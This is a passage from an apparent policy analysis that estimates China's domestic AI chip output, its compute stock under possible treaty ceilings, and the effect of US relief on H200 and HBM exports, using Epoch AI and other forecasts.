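Epoch AI's forecasts have Huawei's output growing about eightfold between 2026 and 2028 when both years are counted the same way. Its figures of 880,000 for 2026 and one million for 2028 show much less growth because the 2028 figure leaves out smuggled memory, stockpiled memory and every chip without HBM. The Council instead started from published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output and assumed growth, without modelling where the memory would come from.

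Epoch AI's 2028 estimate also covers only Huawei. If Huawei's rivals got as much speed from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does, their 35 percent share of CXMT's HBM would add about 450,000 H100e, for a national total of 1.4 million. If Huawei also kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, those chips would add 380,000 H100e at the speed of today's 950PR, or about 760,000 if they were twice as fast. A reasonable central range for China's output in 2028 is therefore 1.4 to 2.2 million H100e.

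Nvidia would make close to 100 million H100e in 2028, about a hundred times Huawei's output. Epoch AI attributes the gap to two factors. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026 because Chinese factories are expanding quickly, and it would get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. More HBM for Huawei would shrink the first ratio but not the second. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would reach only about 11 million H100e.

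The 2030 forecast assumes that by the end of that year China starts 2 million wafers of ordinary and stacked memory a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calls this assumption optimistic. Other estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the forecast to roughly 8 to 13 million H100e.

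Limits on logic chip production could reduce output further. At today's density and a 35 percent yield, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 80,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month for AI chips alone, before packaging losses. China's reported target of 100,000 wafers a month within a year or two also covers phones and everything else. For the 2030 forecast to hold, both industries would therefore have to expand very quickly at the same time.

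### The Ascend roadmap and the gap per chip

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said its next-generation Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. It plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029, each with twice the arithmetic speed of the one before.

| Chip | Date | Speed on 8-bit numbers | H100e |
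|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2026 | 1 petaflop | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 2 petaflops | 1 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 petaflops, if speed doubles | 2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 8 petaflops, if speed doubles | 4 |

Huawei would thus match the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip in 2027. Nvidia's B300, already on sale, does 13.5 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 petaflops. Epoch AI expected this ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin chips, and the Council expected it to reach 17 by the second half of that year.

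Epoch AI's figure compares Rubin with the 950, but Huawei has since promised a faster chip, the 960DT, for early 2027. The 960DT does 4 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, so Rubin would be about nine times as fast. Huawei would still be several years behind, since the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, would be the 970 in late 2028.

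The Ascend 960's early arrival may do little to increase China's total compute output. Each supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960s has up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or about 250 GB per chip. That is also about 250 GB per H100e, compared with 190 GB for the smaller version of the 950DT. As long as HBM limits production, switching from that 950DT to the 960 would reduce the peak compute China can make from the same memory by about a quarter. If logic is the limit instead, switching would gain little, because SMIC makes both chips on the same process and the 960 probably gets most of its extra speed from extra silicon. Buyers would benefit from having fewer, faster chips to connect, cool and program.

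Volume deliveries may also come later than the date a chip is "ready". The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, but according to Xu it may not arrive in volume until early 2027, the quarter in which the 960DT is now due. Both chips need HBM, so Huawei could launch one at scale only by holding back the other. The first 960DTs will probably be samples and test systems.

Huawei has meanwhile cut its largest 960 supernode from the 15,488 chips in its 2025 plan to 4,096. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports an expert's view that the cut reflects shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. That is possible, but the smaller size is weak evidence about Huawei's total chip output, since a customer can buy several small supernodes and link them. Huawei says it can connect up to a million chips that way.

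Huawei's statements about supply are more useful, because a company that wants customers to move from Nvidia has little reason to exaggerate how hard its chips are to buy. Xu said that Huawei can't meet demand inside China and has no plans for a broad expansion abroad. He expects supply and demand for AI hardware to balance worldwide in about 2029, and later in mainland China. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said that China's advanced factories can't satisfy demand for phone chips and AI chips together, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. That suggests Huawei's shortage is not only of memory.

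According to the same press session, Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If these are all 950DTs, the version Huawei sells for training, one customer's cluster would take 80 percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for all of 2026. Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and says each model that large needs a cluster of about 256,000 chips. Seven such clusters of 950s would need 1.8 million chips, or about 900,000 H100e, which is more than Huawei's entire output this year.

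### What a peak-speed count misses

Some disagreements between forecasts come from how they rate each chip rather than how many chips they expect. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The 950PR can work on 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Comparing the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed therefore makes the two look equal. If a treaty let countries choose the format, the same factory output could count for twice as much under one format as under the other.

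Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would equal that of 2.8 million H100s in 2028, or 3.2 percent of Nvidia's, compared with about 1 percent when measured by arithmetic speed. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so being three or four years behind is less of a disadvantage. Bandwidth matters for serving models to users, where reading memory often takes most of the time. A 950DT provides about 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each H100e, more than twice as much as an H100. Under a cap counted in H100e, China could therefore serve more users per unit of headroom than a country that filled its allowance with H100s.

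Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's new supernode has up to 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to have full-speed links to each other. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. This arrangement suits some models, such as "mixture of experts" models, which send each word to a few specialised parts of the network. Spreading those parts over many chips creates a lot of very small messages, which slow links handle fairly well. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how the system performs under heavier traffic.

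Training speed depends on how much of its chips' peak arithmetic speed a cluster achieves. Huawei says its new connections raise that share from 20 to 35 percent in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1.75-fold increase, 李 reports. A simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories, described by 财经网, gives a 2.75-fold increase. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed either figure. If the lower figure is right, a Chinese developer could get as much from 100,000 chips as it previously got from 175,000, and the improvement would use up no headroom.

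Software has been the biggest weakness of Huawei's Ascend chips. Programmers write for Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA platform, which most AI researchers learned first, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers in its offices, and went back to Nvidia. Good software can matter more than a new generation of chips. SemiAnalysis found that one Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many words per second with one model-serving program as with another.

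Liao argues that this gap has narrowed sharply in the past 18 months. Leading laboratories now write much of their code close to the hardware, so CUDA's convenience matters less. Huawei has also changed the 950 to run code written in Nvidia's style. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same commands on both companies' chips. People outside Huawei now make up 61 percent of CANN's developers, according to 财经网. These are signs of effort more than of results. The best evidence that the gap has narrowed would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Ascends. Xu expects a lot of training to move to the 950DT in 2027.

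### The case for a higher forecast

One argument for higher forecasts is that sceptics underestimated Huawei in 2025, and that the company then got around the HBM shortage with the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Epoch AI's 2028 forecast leaves out chips of that kind, partly because nothing in Huawei's published specifications suggested it would make more. Huawei's September roadmap includes a 960PR. If "PR" means the same as it did for the 950, Huawei intends to keep selling chips with slower memory, and HBM supply won't limit its total output.

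Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop limiting Huawei's output, because Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. At a 35 percent yield, that many wafers would provide dies for 6 million Ascend 950s a year. If all of them became 950PRs and a fifth failed in packaging, Huawei would make 2.4 million H100e without using any HBM stacks. Their memory would take about a sixth of CXMT's current wafer output, assuming 1.2 terabytes of working memory on each chip.

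If HBM production also grows as fast as some commentators expect, with about 150,000 wafer starts a month from the end of 2027, output of chips with Chinese HBM could reach about 2.8 million H100e in 2028, twice the central estimate of 1.4 million. Including the 950PRs, China's total output would be about 5 million H100e that year. This would require about 43,000 advanced wafers a month for AI, roughly half the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have by the end of 2027.

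That calculation is physically possible, but wafer supply is its weakest part. Sources put China's total output of advanced wafers at under 20,000 a month in early 2026, and Yu's remark suggests that phone chips and AI chips were still competing for them in the autumn. The mix of chips is also a problem, because data centres can use only a limited number of 950PRs for each 950DT. Better software or new model designs could raise that number, and Huawei sold every 950PR it could make in 2026 while the price rose by a third.

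Five million H100e a year would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The comparison with Nvidia matters less under a compute cap than in an open race, because the cap would stop the American stock from growing. China's ability to use its headroom would depend more on whether its output is closer to 1.4 million or 5 million H100e a year.

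## Which ceilings China could reach on its own

China's stock of compute grows by the chips it makes, minus the ones that break or that their owners switch off for good. After *T* years of an agreement, the stock is

*S*(*T*) = *S*(0)(1 − *d*)^*T* + Σ *Q*(*t*)(1 − *d*)^(*T* − *t*), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

*S*(0) is China's stock of compute on the day the agreement starts, *Q*(*t*) is the compute it adds in year *t*, and *d* is the share of the stock it retires each year. The first term is what remains of the original chips, and the second is what remains of each year's additions. China can reach a ceiling if *S*(*T*) is at least that high, where *T* is the date the agreement ends or comes up for review.

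### How fast chips drop out

Chips leave the stock when they fail or their owners replace them with better ones. The longest good record of failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for nearly seven years. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined running time in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* and found that reliability depended on how well the machine shed heat. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of chips in the best-cooled part of each cabinet lasted three years. After six years, over 90 percent were still working in the coolest positions and over 60 percent in the warmest. If a share *s* survives *n* years, the yearly loss is 1 − *s*^(1/*n*), so these figures imply losses of about 2 to 8 percent a year.

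Current AI chips run hotter. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study, done on its Llama model, that found a failure rate of 9 percent a year, though some of those chips may have needed only a repair. Failures also reduce usable compute in ways that a count of the chip stock doesn't show. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that large systems need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures. Those spares would count against a ceiling even while idle.

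Replacement could raise *d* much further. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, which would mean retiring 17 to 33 percent a year. American cloud companies write their chips off over roughly five or six years, but Fortune (2026) quotes an argument that the chips' useful lives are actually much shorter. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate.

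The case for short chip lifespans is mainly economic. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice the power of the older A100 and does five times the work.

Chinese companies, by contrast, have plenty of electricity and too few chips. Suppose a Chinese data centre uses 2 kilowatts per H100e, about three times the world average. At China's average price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $1,400 per H100e. A replacement costs at least $17,000 per H100e at the early-2026 price of an Ascend 950PR, so scrapping a working chip to save power would rarely make sense. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) said old chips also stay useful for running finished models, where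 quantity can make up for quality. Even Amazon, which can buy Nvidia's newest chips, had never retired an A100 server as of February 2026, according to its cloud chief.

China's failure rate could still be higher than Titan's. Outsiders know little about how long Ascends last, and new hardware often has hidden faults. Titan's operators, for example, had to rework its GPUs three times. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a cluster of smuggled chips. The main calculation below uses a *d* of 5 percent, and a later table covers 2 to 20 percent.

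### Three ceilings and three paths for output

The agreement in this calculation starts on 1 January 2027. It counts working chips by peak arithmetic speed and by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count as China's. China gets no foreign chips, lawful or smuggled, and exports none of its own.

China's starting stock is 4 million H100e. The country had 1.8 million at the end of 2025 and made about a million more in 2026, for a total of 2.8 million, not counting any foreign chips that arrived in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that China has a tenth of the world's stock, which would be about 5 million if the world's 20 million grew 2.5-fold to 50 million during the year. The same growth would put the American stock at about 36 million. That is plausible, since Epoch AI expects 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone in 2026, and Google's chips added another 2 million in the third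 quarter.

The ceilings are 8 million (twice China's stock), 20 million (halfway between the two countries) and 36 million (the American stock at signature).

- **Low output** stays at 1 million H100e a year, about what China made in 2026. Chinese memory replaces the old Korean stockpile, but total output doesn't grow.
- **Middle output** is 1.2 million in 2027 and 1.8 million in 2028, in the centre of the range from the previous section. It then doubles each year to reach 7.2 million in 2030.
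- **High output** is 2 million in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive case for Huawei, and 5 million in 2028, which needs a fast memory ramp and many chips without HBM. It reaches 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, by way of 9 million in 2029.

These forecasts stop at 2030, so each case repeats that year's output in 2031. The next table gives the results in millions of H100e.

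| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low: stock at year end | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Middle: added | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Middle: stock at year end | 5.0 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 22.9 |
| High: added | 2 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| High: stock at year end | 5.8 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 46.4 |

For the middle case after three years, the formula gives 4 × 0.95³ + 1.2 × 0.95² + 1.8 × 0.95 + 3.6, or 9.8 million. The table shows what the stocks would be without ceilings. Under an agreement, China would stop adding to its stock when it reached a ceiling.

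| Ceiling | Headroom | Output | Headroom filled after 3 years | After 5 years | Year China reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 4 million | Low | 57% | 90% | 2032 |
| | | Middle | all | all | 2029 |
| | | High | all | all | 2028 |
| 20 million | 16 million | Low | 14% | 23% | never |
| | | Middle | 36% | all | 2031 |
| | | High | 94% | all | 2030 |
| 36 million | 32 million | Low | 7% | 11% | never |
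| | | Middle | 18% | 59% | 2034 |
| | | High | 47% | all | 2031 |

Over a three-year agreement, China could double its stock unless its output stalled, but it could not reach the American level even if everything went well for its factories. The ceiling of 20 million is the hardest to judge, because middle output would leave almost two-thirds of the headroom unused after three years, while high output would nearly fill it.

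Smuggling could determine whether China reaches the ceiling in the closest case. If output were low but 600,000 H100e a year kept arriving illegally, roughly the flow that customs records suggest for 2026, China would have almost exactly 8 million H100e by the end of 2029.

The retirement rate matters most when output is low, as the stocks below show (in millions of H100e).

| Retired each year | Low output, 3 years | Low, 5 years | Middle output, 3 years | Middle, 5 years |
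|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 24.1 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 22.9 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 21.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 18.0 |

With steady output, the stock stops growing when retirements equal additions, at annual output divided by the retirement rate (*Q* ÷ *d*). A million H100e a year can therefore sustain a stock of at most 20 million if China retires 5 percent a year, or 5 million if it retires 20 percent. So the low case never reaches the two upper ceilings, however long the agreement lasts. When output is growing quickly, most of the chips are new and retirement reduces the stock much less. Even with 20 percent retired each year, middle output brings China within 2 percent of the lowest ceiling in three years.

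### Everything turns on 2029 and 2030

In both the middle and high cases, about 85 percent of the compute China adds in five years arrives after 2028. A ceiling of 27 million H100e would leave a gap of 23 million. If China added 1 million a year, filling that gap would take 23 years even if no chips wore out, and China would never fill it if 5 percent of its chips retired each year. At the 12 to 18 million a year in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, filling it would take between one and two years.

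Epoch AI estimates just under 1 million for 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Most of the jump to 2030 comes from two assumptions, which together multiply output about 14 times. The first is that China will start about 600,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030, 5.5 times the roughly 110,000 at CXMT and XMC at the end of 2028. The second is that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, with 384 GB of memory, or 96 GB per H100e. The Ascend 960 has about 250 GB per H100e, so the 980 would get 2.6 times as much compute from the same memory.

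The second assumption is weaker than it looks. Huawei hasn't published specifications for the 980, and Epoch AI calls the memory figure highly uncertain. The 960 needs more memory per H100e than its predecessor, the 950DT. If the 980 needed as much as the 960, the same factories would produce 5 to 7 million H100e in 2030, slightly below the middle case. A chip that needed less memory per H100e would also put more strain on SMIC's wafer supply.

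Still, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* has China keeping up better than the low case implies. It projects that China's share of global AI compute, measured by power, will rise from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031. It puts Europe at 21 gigawatts, or about 5 percent, which implies around 63 gigawatts for China. At 2 kilowatts per H100e, that would run about 32 million H100e, between the middle and high cases. But the 15 percent is an assumption rather than an estimate of what Chinese factories could make, so it may include foreign chips.

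An observer in 2027 won't be able to tell which path China is on from its stock alone. At the end of that year, the three cases differ by only 1 million H100e, less than the uncertainty about how much China already holds. By the end of 2029, they differ by almost 13 million. HBM wafer starts and memory yields would give an earlier signal.

### How long the agreement runs, and when it starts

Because China's output grows so steeply, doubling the term would more than double the headroom it could fill. The table shows, in millions of H100e, how much headroom China could fill if the ceiling were too high to stop it.

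| Length of agreement | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| 5 years | 3.6 | 18.9 | 42.4 |

Lengthening the agreement from three years to five more than triples the headroom China could reach in the middle case. Under low output, reachable headroom grows by little more than half, because China adds the same amount each year and retires more. A Chinese government that expected its factories to do well would gain a lot from a longer agreement, or from a review that could extend the agreement without lowering the ceiling. Under a one-year agreement, China could use almost none of the headroom under the upper two ceilings on any of these paths.

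Tighter US controls on chipmaking tools could undo much of that gain. If strict enforcement of the MATCH Act moved China from the middle path to the low one, the headroom it could fill in five years would fall from 18.9 million to 3.6 million.

The start date matters most for a ceiling tied to the American stock, because each year of delay would add far more to China's headroom than to its ability to fill it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the American stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from 36 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 90 million at the end of 2027. If the two countries signed then, China would start with 5 to 6 million H100e and have about 84 million of headroom. Even high Chinese output would add only 44 million by the end of 2031.

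A ceiling at twice China's own stock would move much less, rising from 8 million to about 10 million over the same year in the middle case. Chinese output would rise too.

### What the cap counts

China could reach the ceiling much more easily under a cap that counted chips, because Huawei makes many slow chips. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 to show how many years Huawei would need, at this year's rate, to match one year of Nvidia's output. Huawei's bandwidth figure is the sum of the memory bandwidth of each kind of chip Epoch AI expects it to make.

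| Unit of the cap | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 | Years for Huawei to match Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1.15 million | about 21 million | 18 |
| Arithmetic speed, in H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Measuring compute by memory bandwidth helps Huawei only a little in 2026. The advantage grows by 2028, but China would still be far from reaching a ceiling set at the American stock, whichever unit is used.

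The choice of unit matters far less if the ceiling is a multiple of China's own stock, because the unit affects both the existing stock and the additions. The 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 was roughly 4.7 million chips, including 1.5 million slow H20s. Companies other than Nvidia sold about 1.3 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. At that rate, China would double its number of chips in a little under two years. Chinese factories make about 1 million H100e a year, so doubling the total arithmetic speed of its chips would take about as long.

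Counting chips would also defeat the purpose of an equal ceiling, because the United States could replace its old chips with faster ones without using more of its allowance. If both countries held 10 million chips, an American fleet of Nvidia Rubins would have about nine times the peak 4-bit speed of a Chinese fleet of Ascend 960DTs. China would use up its headroom sooner but end up further behind. Beijing would do better to ask for a unit that includes memory, which would favour its chips slightly without rewarding the United States for upgrading.

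If the treaty rated the Ascend 950 at its 4-bit speed, which is twice its 8-bit speed, China could also reach the 8 million ceiling sooner than the tables suggest, without gaining any compute.

### Electricity, buildings and money

Electricity wouldn't stop China from reaching any of these ceilings. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts of power, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so the table uses 2 kilowatts per H100e.

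| Ceiling | Power needed | Electricity in a year | Share of China's 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 16 GW | 140 TWh | 1.3% |
| 20 million | 40 GW | 350 TWh | 3.3% |
| 36 million | 72 GW | 631 TWh | 5.9% |

China has added over 2,500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of yearly generation since 2019, or about 420 TWh a year, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The top ceiling would use about a year and a half of growth at that rate. JPMorganChase also cites a BloombergNEF forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, nearly six times as much as the United States. Much of that will be solar and wind, which run only part of the time, but the additions would still far exceed what the top ceiling requires.

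Buildings are unlikely to be the limit either. The United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data centres to China's 31.9, a lead of 1.7 to one, but its lead in AI compute is around nine to one, so China is much shorter of chips than of buildings. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle. If that were true of their capacity too, the empty space could hold about 13 million H100e, more than the lowest ceiling allows. However, the estimate dates from early 2025, and many of these buildings would need new cooling and wiring for dense racks of AI chips. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

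It is less clear whether China has enough money. An Ascend 950PR costs about $17,000 per H100e, and a 950DT about $40,000 if Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 a chip is right. On the middle path, China would add 6.6 million H100e in the first three years, which would cost $37 billion to $88 billion a year. Goedecke estimates that server racks make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a data centre, so the data centres would cost at least $53 billion to $126 billion a year in total. Chinese firms spent $98 billion on AI in 2025, according to JPMorganChase, compared with $490 billion for American firms. China could probably afford the middle path, though it would need to raise its spending if chip prices stayed at the upper end.

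The high path would be much harder to pay for. At the 950PR's price, 15 million H100e in 2030 would cost $255 billion, more than two and a half times what Chinese firms spent on AI in 2025. Later chips should cost less per H100e, but the total would still be large for companies with modest AI sales. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The state would probably have to pay for part of the high path.

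But current spending is a poor guide to what China would pay, because there are few chips to buy. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese cloud companies' capital spending will stay largely flat to 2027, and attributes this mainly to the chip shortage. There would probably be enough demand for more chips. ChinaTalk's companion article estimates that if the work of serving AI models in China grew fivefold in 2026, the country would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Correcting the article's double-counting of idle chips lowers that to about 6 million, still about 50% more than China is likely to have. On the low and middle paths, China would therefore run out of chips before it ran out of customers, power or buildings. Money might become the limit first only on the high path.

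## What each kind of US relief would add

If output followed the middle path, China's own factories could fill 36 percent of the headroom under a 20 million H100e ceiling in three years. Looser US controls could fill some of the rest, but how quickly would depend on whether they allowed exports of chips or chipmaking equipment. An H200 can be running within weeks of reaching a data centre in Shenzhen. A scanner delivered to SMIC might take most of a year to contribute to a finished accelerator, but it would still be making chips long after the H200 had failed and the agreement had ended.

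### Finished chips

President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS began reviewing licences case by case and limited China's purchases to half of what American customers buy. AI Frontiers estimates that this limit could allow up to 2 million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by April.

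An H200 counts as one H100e, so 2 million of them would be more than twice Huawei's 2026 output if Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e is right, and nearly three times if the lower estimate of 720,000 is. H200s also come with their own HBM, so they would not compete with Huawei's chips for CXMT's scarce supply. But the allowance may not grow much, because it depends on how many chips of the same class American buyers purchase, and they have moved on to newer ones. Extending the allowance to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could soon require an act of Congress, because the defence bill that includes the MATCH Act would also ban Blackwell sales to China.

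Only a small part of the US allowance of H200 chips for China has reached the mainland. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to an August report (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Each company's allowance is up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington has approved ten companies, which suggests a total of at most 1 million. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

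By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two unnamed people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The same article cites a July report in The Information that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At a price of $25,000 a chip, which is a rough guess, that is 96,000 chips. If all 600,000 had been sold that quarter, they would have cost only $4,000 each. Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July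 unlikely. Nvidia may not have recorded some of the sales yet, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number of chips.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. If the 600,000 chips exist, releasing them would immediately add the equivalent of more than two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. They would also complicate drafting a cap. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. A treaty that did the same and counted idle chips would count 600,000 H100e against China's limit even though nobody can switch them on.

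China is also buying weaker chips that need no relief. By October, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had together ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, Nvidia graphics cards that comply with US export rules, according to AsiaOne. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that an H200 has nine times the processing power those rules normally allow. If each card has a ninth of an H200's processing power, 3 million would add about 330,000 H100e, a useful supplement to a year's domestic output.

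#### How far H200s would go

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if China were sold 3 million H200s in 2026, it would acquire more compute that year than its factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. To avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales, the Council used its aggressive case for Huawei's output, which now looks too high for 2026.

Including about 1 million H100e it made itself, China would have gained 4 million in the year. Its factories would pass 4 million a year in 2028 on the high path, but not until 2030 on the middle path.

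On the middle path, two million H200s delivered in 2027 would let China fill 48 percent of the headroom under the 20 million ceiling after three years, instead of 36 percent. On the low path, they would bring China just to the 8 million ceiling, which it would otherwise miss by 1.7 million. To reach the 20 million ceiling in three years, China would need about 3.6 million H200s a year on top of middle-path output, far more than any licence so far allows.

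Washington can stop new deliveries quickly, as it showed in April 2025 when it required a licence for the H20, but it can't recover chips already in Chinese data centres. If 5 percent fail or are retired each year, 2.3 million of 3 million H200s would still be running after five years. Nvidia could refuse to repair them, which would raise the failure rate.

#### The case against selling them, and a proposal to count total compute

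The Council on Foreign Relations objects that large sales would let Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones and let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad. If four companies shared 3 million H200s equally, each would have 750,000. That is nearly three times what xAI's Colossus in Memphis held in late 2025, when the Council ranked it the largest AI data centre.

Trump's officials reply that sales keep Chinese customers on American technology, and that the H200 is already a generation behind. The second argument is in line with US policy before 2022, which generally aimed for a lead of one or two generations in key technologies.

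Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment argue in AI Frontiers that a one-generation lead in chips gives the US little protection if China can buy enough older ones. They propose managing the ratio between the two countries' total compute. Washington would allow sales only of chips that match what China can already make in quantity, and would limit volumes to keep US compute at perhaps eight or nine times China's. The H200 would not qualify today because it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. It could qualify once the Ascend 960DT, which roughly equals an H100, is widely available.

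Their ratio is much stricter than it sounds once the American stock has stopped growing. The table uses the middle path for Chinese output and the stocks assumed for the end of 2026 (36 million H100e in the United States and 4 million in China).

| American stock | China's limit at 8 to 1 | Room for imports at the end of 2026 | Room for imports at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows to 90 million in 2027 | 4.5 million, then 11.3 million | 0.5 million | 6.3 million |
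| Frozen at 36 million by an agreement | 4.5 million | 0.5 million | none, since China would hold 5 million |

Representative John Moolenaar wants to allow sales only while the American lead is at least ten to one. By these figures, the lead is nine to one, so he would allow no sales now.

An equal ceiling is meant to produce a one-to-one ratio, so a rule that preserves an eight-to-one lead could not operate alongside it for long. But Washington could keep the rule's method by licensing each year only as many chips as China would need, beyond what its own factories make, to reach an agreed point on the way to the ceiling.

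Phillips-Robins and Tan admit that the counting would be hard. Washington would have to estimate Chinese production, smuggling and chip lifespans, and an error in a yearly estimate would lead it to wrongly approve or block a year's orders. The effects would outlast that year because chips stay in use for years. Under a treaty, Chinese declarations and inspections of Chinese factories and data centres could improve those estimates, if Beijing let inspectors in.

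### High-bandwidth memory

A million foreign HBM stacks would let Huawei make about 100,000 H100e. The sum uses the Ascend 950DT, which has four stacks and half an H100's speed, and assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging:

- 1,000,000 stacks ÷ 4 stacks per chip = 250,000 chips
- 250,000 chips × 0.8 = 200,000 working chips
- 200,000 chips × 0.5 H100e = 100,000 H100e

Matching China's 2026 output of about 1 million H100e would therefore take 10 million memory stacks a year. China bought on that scale before the 2024 ban took full effect, when Samsung was short of customers, but memory is now scarce. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 need about 47 million stacks at eight per chip, so a Chinese order for 10 million would be about a fifth the size of Nvidia's.

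Chinese factories would also need enough logic dies to go with the memory. The dies for ten million stacks would take about 8,300 advanced wafers a month at a 35 percent yield. If SMIC makes only 20,000 of these wafers a month and half go to AI, it could not supply enough dies for both those stacks and CXMT's own 2027 output.

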